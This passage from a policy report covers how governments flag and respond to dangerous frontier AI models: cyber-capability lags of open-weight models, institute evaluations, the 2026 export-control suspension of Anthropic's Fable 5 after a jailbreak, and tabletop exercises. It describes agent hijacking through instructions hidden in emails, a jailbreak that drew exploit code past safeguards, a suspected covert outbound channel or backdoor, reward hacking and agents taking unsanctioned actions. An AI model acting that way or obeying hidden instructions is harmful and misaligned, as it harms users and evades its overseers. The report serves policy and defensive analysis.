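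The gap was wider on longer attacks. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. This is the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks to test them on. V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

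CAISI measures the lag with a statistical model from educational testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. If $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$ and $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$, the probability that the model solves the task is:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI fits these numbers to all its results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on any given task, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

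AISI's five-month estimate for V4 Pro covers short cyber tasks, while CAISI's eight-month estimate combines cyber with software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Both institutes found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber. An official who hears that a model is "some months behind" should ask which capabilities the estimate covers.

In November, the Israeli company A Security tested two Chinese open-weight models against five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The Chinese models matched or beat all five at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The best Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found 93% of the flaws and the best closed model found 86%, a difference of about one flaw per simulated site, since each site had 14.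 The company sells the kind of system it was testing and did not include Anthropic's models. The result suggests that the lag can disappear on some tasks, but it does not refute AISI's estimate.

Defenders can use the four-to-seven-month lag to prepare. Mythos Preview showed a large jump in cyber capability in April 2026, so open-weight models would match it between August and November if the lag holds. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, but these models have improved quickly since. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April.

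Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave it the highest cyber score of any open-weight model, and that the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. On one important benchmark, it trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was already in use in June, by only three percentage points.

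Moonshot filtered out hacking data, but this did little to limit the risk, since the model still far outscored its predecessor, which got 33 on the company's own benchmark. Moonshot concluded that better training in ordinary programming had also made the model better at hacking. If so, a developer can't rely on filtering alone to keep a strong coding model from becoming good at hacking.

Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower ability.

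### Foreign origin or control

Almost every frontier model is foreign to four of the five governments, because American companies build most of them. If foreign origin is on the ministers' list, it probably means control by a company that answers to a rival state. In published official tests, the rival state has been China. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence".

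CAISI published a large evaluation of this kind in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its clearest security finding was about agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

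These technical faults would matter to a bank using the model no matter who had made it. Other parts of the evaluation were political. CAISI counted inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' answers and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. Biased answers matter to someone who uses the model to learn about Taiwan, but they don't make the model easier to hack.

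The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Results from three models made by one company cannot establish that about foreign AI in general. Some of the findings also soon became outdated. CAISI reported in 2025 that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

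CAISI's later evaluations were more restrained. In November 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but said it still lagged behind leading American models. The V4 Pro evaluation in May covered only capability and cost.

The GLM-5.2 evaluation in July tested security again, and its results weaken the case for treating a model's origin as a sign of poor security. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks tailored to it by an automated system for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but far more than American ones.

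Part of the remaining difference may come from GLM-5.2 being open-weight rather than Chinese. For the security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its online service. This is a fair test of what someone can do with a downloaded model, but a less fair comparison of how carefully Chinese and American companies build their products. Testing American open-weight models under the same conditions would better separate the two explanations.

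Foreign control could still matter in ways these tests don't measure. Researchers at Cohere Labs found that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running offline, occasionally tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing. It also tried to download files from one in Singapore. Colville reported that other security companies reproduced the findings and thought a training accident was the more likely explanation, though none ruled out a deliberate backdoor.

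The attempts to send text to Beijing occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, and testers would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. An ordinary evaluation would probably miss a fault this rare, whether accidental or not.

Chinese law is another reason for concern because it regulates how companies disclose the software flaws they find. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai took down its public record of flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found and said it would publish future ones through state databases. No test of the model could reveal this arrangement, so a model's origin gives officials information that technical results do not.

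Governments don't treat a model's country of origin consistently. Sabin reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* that US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, intends to test and deploy the strongest models whatever their country of origin. Its chief AI officer said operators might want an open-source model made in China. The command can presumably isolate such a model better than most users could, so its position doesn't contradict a warning to ordinary businesses. But it suggests that American officials treat origin as a reason for precautions and not always as a reason to avoid a model.

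### Action beyond instructions

A model acts beyond its instructions when it does something that neither its user nor its developer authorised. This differs from misuse because nobody has to intend harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests. The White House accord addresses the same property through its controls on unexpected access to systems.

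Testers look for this behavior by giving a model tools and a task, setting limits on what it may do, and reading the record of what it did. One common cause is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as its designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points during the race. The program outscored human players by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets, without ever finishing the race. A modern agent with network access can do more harm with the same kind of shortcut.

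A count of unauthorised actions depends on how clearly the testers set the limits. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported flaws outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. This is a problem for a defender who has permission to test only some systems, but it would matter little to an attacker. Testers who set broader limits would have recorded fewer violations.

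Evidence from real use is also incomplete. Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems. None of the papers Colville examined reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or causing an incident outside the company. Such incidents may not have happened, or the companies may not have disclosed them, since Chinese rules require serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but not to the public.

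### Poor protection of the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets most of what an open-weight release would give everyone. Officials therefore have reason to care how well developers protect their weights, and the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

Testers have to inspect the company to learn how well it protects a model's files from theft, because they can't find out by asking the model questions. They need to know who can copy the files, how the company checks its staff, and whether it would notice a large transfer. They can grade the protection by the strongest attacker it should stop, from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service, and they can hire people to attempt a theft.

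The size of a model's files affects how long they take to copy. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes and needs almost seven hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company could notice the transfer, or limit outgoing traffic so that copying takes months. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and needs about two minutes over the same connection.

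An inspection's main weakness is that it tests the company's defences only against the methods the inspectors try. A skilled intelligence service may have other methods, and a successful thief has good reason to keep the theft secret. The defences also change after the inspection as the company adds employees, offices and data centres.

### Three models compared

Three hypothetical models show how these properties work as triggers. The first is a closed American flagship model, trained on well over $10^{25}$ FLOP by a company with billions in revenue. The second is a downloadable Chinese model about six months behind the first, trained on $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, as in the earlier example, by a developer about the size of Z.ai. The third is a small biology model from a university laboratory. It has seven billion parameters, was trained on two trillion units of genetic data, and proposes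 DNA sequences instead of answering questions.

| Would this trigger catch the model? | Closed US flagship | Downloadable Chinese model | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute over $10^{25}$ FLOP | Yes | No, just under | No, under 1% of the line |
| Revenue over $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| Cyber capability | Yes | Depends on the line | No |
| Biology capability | Yes, if testers look | Yes, if testers look | Only with a specialised test |
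| Weak safeguards | If testers find a jailbreak | Yes | No, there is no chat to test |
| Open weights | No | Yes | Yes, if the laboratory publishes them |
| Foreign origin or control | Not in the US | Yes | Depends on the laboratory |
| Action beyond instructions | If testers give it tools | If testers give it tools | No, it does not act on its own |
| Poor protection of the weights | Only through an inspection | Does not apply | Only through an inspection, if unpublished |

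A flagship model's compute and revenue alone would bring it to officials' attention, and they could then spend their effort on the more demanding tests. Its developer is also the most likely to have a testing agreement already, so triggers that are easy to check add little.

The Chinese model doesn't meet either of the triggers that are easy to check, though it falls only just short of the one for compute. Its open weights and origin would still draw scrutiny, and officials can establish both without testing. If officials fix the threshold for cyber capability at the level the American flagship had reached when it first worried them, the Chinese model will cross it about six months later. If they raise the threshold with each new flagship, a model that stays six months behind may never cross it, even as it becomes able to attack more and more real networks. A fixed threshold makes more sense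 for open-weight models, because the harm depends on how strong the defences are, not on how good the best closed model is.

Officials could also use a combination of properties to decide which models to review. Reviewing every open-weight model would include thousands of harmless ones, and moderate cyber capability alone might not justify a review if the developer can still withdraw the model. A model with both properties probably deserves a review, ideally before the developer publishes the weights. British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported their results on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning but gave neither government any power over the release.

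The biology model is the easiest to miss. Its training took about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and its laboratory may have no revenue. A standard question set would not work on it because it can't answer questions, and a jailbreak test would not work either. If the laboratory is in an allied country and keeps the weights private, the model would not meet any trigger that can be checked without testing. A pathogen specialist might still find that it proposes dangerous sequences, but officials would have had no trigger for consulting one.

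To catch a model like this, officials would need a trigger based on its training data, such as a large amount of data on dangerous viruses. This would be nearly as easy to check as compute, because developers normally know what data they used. It would also catch a lot of ordinary vaccine research, so someone with biological training would still have to review each flagged model and decide which ones to test.

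## What governments do once a model is flagged

Once officials believe a model is dangerous, they can advise its developer privately, press for stronger safeguards, ask for a staged release, bar foreign nationals from using the model, or get it withdrawn for everyone. This list, ordered from mildest to most severe, is based on what the US government did in 2026 rather than a published procedure.

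### The power behind each response

Governments need no legal power to advise a developer privately. Testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer has reason to listen because government specialists know things about weapons and attacks that it can't easily learn elsewhere. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations helped the company attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). UK AISI can do little more than advise when a model is American.

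When officials press for stronger safeguards, they usually rely on the same goodwill. They have more leverage if the company needs something from them, such as an export licence. A stricter filter has a downside for the company because it also blocks more harmless requests, which annoys paying customers.

A staged release, in which a few approved partners get the model before the public, also starts with a request. The testing framework in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary route, S&P Global (2026) reported.

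Restrictions by nationality are legally binding. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if the transfer happens inside the United States. The Commerce Department can therefore require a licence to share the technology with a Canadian engineer in California as well as with a bank in Toronto, and prosecutors can pursue a company that ignores the requirement.

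Withdrawal has the weakest legal basis of the five. The Commerce Department did not order Anthropic to cut off American customers in June, but it got a worldwide withdrawal because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones.

### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

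The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, with the right prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

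Checking logins would not have been enough. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that many companies had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee might use Fable 5 through an internal tool without an Anthropic account.

A US official confirmed the next day that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff had met officials almost every day since Friday, and on Monday they had a meeting at the Commerce Department.

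On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before he issued the order.

### What prompted the order

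Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern, but that the company understood the jailbreak to be the cause. The two explanations are compatible, since the users Lutnick was worried about might use the jailbreak to misuse Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the restriction, cited both explanations.

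They disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on models already on sale. If the result is right, the technique gave attackers nothing new. A better jailbreak might still have done so, and officials may have been worried about that.

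The administration also blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his concerns to the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

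That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, its findings were a poor basis for an emergency order. But CAISI may have reached that view later, and the account comes only from Anthropic.

Politics may have influenced the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Officials may therefore have given Anthropic less benefit of the doubt. But two weeks after the order, they also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and accounts of the episode mention no such dispute with OpenAI. This suggests that officials were genuinely worried about cyber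 capability.

### Export law and a model that stays at home

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. He used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence.

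Such a letter is quick to issue. Kessler said it does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also said that no interagency review had taken place. But this means nobody outside the Commerce Department has to check the evidence. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules for everyone.

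The four House members understood that Lutnick had invoked a regulation on military intelligence uses, and asked for the factual basis. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for identifying an emerging technology. A company challenging a similar order would probably start with these two questions.

Anthropic could also argue that nothing had been exported. The model's weights stay on servers in the United States, and a user in Ottawa sends a request and gets an answer. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover such remote access. The government's best reply is that access to a powerful model resembles access to controlled technical knowledge, which the deemed-export rule covers. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) considered the law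 unsettled. Anthropic complied with the order, so the episode did not resolve the question.

According to the America First Policy Institute, a reportedly leaked copy of the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and some reports said that a successor to Mythos, which the controls did not cover, had finished training in late June. If so, Anthropic's foreign employees could have used a stronger model than the ones the government had barred them from using.

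### How access returned

On 26 June, in a second letter, which Axios saw, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the controls if circumstances changed.

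The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Neither side published a list of conditions. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). After the partial return, Axios had noted that it was unclear how the company had addressed the original concerns. Anthropic's account of what it changed is therefore the best evidence of what ended the restriction.

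Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the fix probably did little to hinder attackers, though it closed the specific gap that had alarmed officials.

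Anthropic also made several commitments to the government, some of which built on earlier cooperation:

- early access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the government's testers;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and early sight of the company's threat reports;
- computing power for government testing and research.

These commitments may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to future models. They also show what a government can gain from a restriction it later lifts. Lutnick mentioned only one commitment in his June letter, that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and gave no details.

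Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for added capability. A common scale would make it easier to debate whether a response is proportionate, but the companies drafting this one sell the models it would apply to and have an interest in a high threshold for government action.

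### Holding back GPT-5.6 before release

Officials can slow a model's release without using export law. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

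OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, with around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The company assessed the main model, Sol, as below the highest level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working exploit on its own.

Those involved disagreed about who was in charge. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In public, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. A White House official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

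The White House was right about the law, since OpenAI could have refused. But Anthropic had lost its two best models overnight two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid the same treatment. Altman's memo probably better describes what happened in practice, although he may also have preferred his staff to blame the government for the delay.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch all three versions of GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was only five days shorter than the Anthropic restriction, but it did much less damage because most customers had not yet built anything on the model. OpenAI still objected that the arrangement kept its best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad.

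In September, OpenAI let ordinary customers use GPT-6 Astra for most work but gave only a small group its full cyber capabilities. An accountant in Auckland loses nothing, but a security team there may lose the capabilities it wanted most. This approach also depends on how well the safeguards hold, because the model ordinary customers use still has the restricted skills. A limited release like the one for GPT-5.6 depends more on choosing trustworthy customers. Altman's brief public remarks about the government's review of Astra do not establish whether officials asked for this restriction.

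### What the allies lost, and what they asked for

Canadian customers lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, along with everyone else. Two days later the prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to "just accept this" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He wanted "redundancy" and "diversification" in the AI that countries use for security and critical systems (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*).

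Canada was already worried about dependence. On 4 June, eight days before the restriction, Carney launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that includes a national supercomputer and other computing infrastructure under Canadian control. The government also wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 (The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The second goal may conflict with the first, because if most of the new users choose American models, Canada will be more exposed to a decision in Washington even with more computers of its own.

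Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argued that Canadians had worried about foreign control of their data and infrastructure but overlooked the risk of losing access to the best models. When he wrote in July, the formal controls had ended and Fable 5 was back, but the more powerful Mythos 5 was still limited to government-approved organisations. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for its other American and international partners, so allied defenders did not yet have it back.

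The G7 leaders met in Évian from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about exempting "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users so that allies could use the models to strengthen their own cyber defences. Diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said these partners could be countries or companies. A White House official made no promises in reply, saying only that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies" (Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*).

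French President Emmanuel Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, and he expected progress on access within weeks (Stargardter, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that the risk is shared because European and American financial systems are interconnected (The National, 2026). An attack on a European bank could cause losses in New York, so withholding defensive tools from that bank could also hurt Americans.

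In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Diplomats had said beforehand that they expected no statement on trusted partners. Nine days later, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again, but the organisations that got it back were American.

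A G7 scheme would also leave out Australia and New Zealand unless the members extended it, because neither belongs to the group. Both attended the Sydney meeting ten weeks later, where the five security ministers promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". The June shutdown was probably one reason for that wording, since it had just shown four of the five governments how quickly they could lose access to a model, though no minister has said so. If the ministers meant the wording as a response to the shutdown, it was a weak one, because they addressed it to industry when the US government had cut off access.

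### Whether a restriction buys useful time

The strongest case for Lutnick's action is that on 12 June he could not be sure how bad the jailbreak was. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. If the technique had unlocked the full cyber skills of Mythos 5, each day the model stayed online would have given criminals and foreign services more chances to find flaws before defenders could repair them. Restoring the model later would be easier than undoing a break-in. The America First Policy Institute similarly argued that Americans' safety should come before a company's profits.

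The time a restriction gives defenders depends on what attackers can use instead. If Anthropic's comparison was right, attackers could already find the same flaws with other models, including Kimi K2.7, so the 18 days gave defenders almost no benefit against that technique. Restricting a capability that only one company has can give defenders more time, though probably not much more than four to seven months, which is how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks that summer.

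Defenders also need good tools to use the time well. The reported jailbreak was in Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, and the defenders Anthropic had chosen lost access to it for at least two weeks. They still had other Anthropic models, which limited the harm. Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence could justify checking foreign partners more closely, but it was a poor reason to cut off American defenders. Suspending only Fable 5, and giving Anthropic a few days to sort its Mythos 5 partners by nationality, would have dealt with the jailbreak with less harm.

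The loss of trust may last longer than the restriction did. Within a week of the order, Carney was urging countries to diversify, and Macron was warning that fear of a shut-off would put buyers off American AI. Few alternatives to American models are as capable, and many of the best downloadable ones are Chinese. A Canadian utility could run one of these on its own servers, where nobody else could switch it off. After the order, that makes them attractive despite any security warnings from American officials. Carney did not suggest Chinese models, and his government would have good reasons to keep them out of critical systems, but private companies may be less careful.

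The United States could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which allied agencies and infrastructure operators would keep their access during a restriction. That would require vetting them, and each additional partner would give a foreign intelligence service another possible way in. But Lutnick's second letter already exempted a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, so the department knows how to write such an exemption and would have to add allied organisations to the list before the next emergency.

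## How a national AI tabletop exercise works

On 12 June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 in a single evening, and their governments had no say in it. Officials can rehearse for such an event in a tabletop exercise, where a bad decision has no real consequences. The method is much the same for a flood, a bank failure or a dangerous AI model, but the scenario and some of the participants change.

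### From the objective to the fixes

Organisers start with an objective, ideally a question that the exercise can answer, such as "Can we warn every hospital within three hours of learning that a model threatens them?" The exercise could show that the government can't do this. An objective like "Test our readiness for AI" is too vague, because nobody could say afterwards whether the government was ready.

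Organisers then write a scenario and settle its technical facts in advance, so that the experts don't spend the exercise arguing about whether it could happen. Many start from a template. CISA's *Communications CTEP Situation Manual* (2025), for telecoms exercises, has a blank space for the title, two modules (each a stage of the story followed by a discussion), extra discussion questions and an appendix of case studies.

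Most participants play themselves, since the exercise is meant to show what people in their jobs know and can do. Other people play whoever is missing, such as the developer, a journalist or a foreign government. A facilitator runs the session, and observers take notes. Participants usually get background reading beforehand but don't see the scenario until the day. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) recommends this approach for workplace exercises.

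The facilitator then releases injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision. Here is an invented morning for a country that has no frontier developers of its own:

| Time | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | An ally's intelligence agency warns that a new foreign model can break into a common hospital records system. The warning is classified and has no test details. | Who may read it, and who tells the health department? |
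| 9:40 | The developer says its own tests found nothing and asks for the evidence. | Can officials share any of it without the ally's consent? |
| 10:20 | A hospital loses access to its patient records. Nobody knows why. | Do officials warn every hospital now, or wait for the cause? |
| 11:00 | The minister asks whether the government can make the developer cut off access. | Which law allows it, and who signs the order? |
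| 11:30 | A journalist has the warning and will publish in 20 minutes. | Who speaks, and what can they confirm? |

Early choices affect later ones. If the team keeps the warning inside the intelligence agency at 9:00, nobody in the health department is ready to call hospitals at 10:20. At 11:00 the lawyers may find that the government has no power over a company abroad and can only ask it to cooperate. The exercise lets officials discover this limit before a real emergency.

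Much of an exercise's value depends on how hard the facilitator presses for details. If someone says they would check the policy, the National AI Centre tells facilitators to ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. Similarly, if a minister's adviser says "we would ask the company to pause the model", the facilitator can ask who would call, whom they would reach on a Sunday and what they would do if the company refused.

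Time limits stop participants from putting off a decision until they know more. The Australian guide suggests an hour per scenario, half of it for injects and the discussion they prompt. But a facilitator can skip three days between modules, so an exercise is a poor way to measure how long a real response would take.

Some real decisions have to be made before officials can meet. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Officials can use an exercise to settle in advance who may disconnect a system without asking anyone. In the alert MeriTalk was reporting on, issued on 30 November 2026, CISA urged organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack and to exercise their response plans regularly.

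In the debrief, participants go over what went wrong. The Australian guide recommends a no-blame discussion. An official who expects punishment won't admit that she didn't know whom to call. Avoiding blame may be harder in a national exercise, where her boss or a minister could be in the room.

The organisers then write an after-action report, which should record what participants decided, what they lacked and what needs to change. The agency that ran the exercise often writes the report itself, so it has a reason to dwell on successes. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), a report on a national cyber exercise, puts a section called "Key Achievements" before its overview of the exercise.

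Finally, each fix needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, and ideally a second exercise to check that it works. The Australian guide aims for no more than three priority issues and one to three actions that the organisation could realistically take in the next few months. A national exercise would produce a longer list, and some fixes, such as a new legal power, could take a year or more.

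### Discussions, drills and model tests

Participants in a tabletop exercise discuss what they would do, while those in a live drill have to do it. An official who has to phone the developer's head of security, for example, may find that the number is out of date. Drills are better at exposing broken equipment, missing passwords and absent staff, but they take longer and disrupt normal work. Some actions, such as disconnecting a power company, are also too risky to practise for real, whereas a discussion can cover five such decisions in a morning.

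Technical work on real systems exposes software flaws that a discussion would not find. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran internal hackathons in which staff used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public sector systems, which they then patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But a hackathon doesn't show whether anyone has the authority to shut down a hospital's network outside working hours.

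The organisers of a tabletop exercise decide what the fictional model can do, so if players fail to stop it from shutting down the electricity grid, that isn't evidence that a real model could do it. Model testers can improve an exercise by helping to write it. For example, they could base the fictional model on a real one that has completed a particular cyber range, and tell the organisers which defences the range lacked.

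A smooth exercise is also weak evidence that a government is ready. If half of all possible groups of officials would expose a particular gap in the plan, a single exercise has an even chance of missing it, and three exercises with different groups still have a one-in-eight chance of all missing it. Failures are more informative. If the government's own lawyers can't name the legal power they would use, the government has a problem even if another group could have named it.

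### CISA's two exercises in 2024

The best-documented government exercises on AI in the five countries are two that CISA ran in 2024. For the first, in June, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, led the exercise, which CISA described as the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents.

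The government participants included the FBI, the NSA and the departments of defence and justice. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, and many of the others sold security products. People from foreign governments also attended, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, which did not name the countries.

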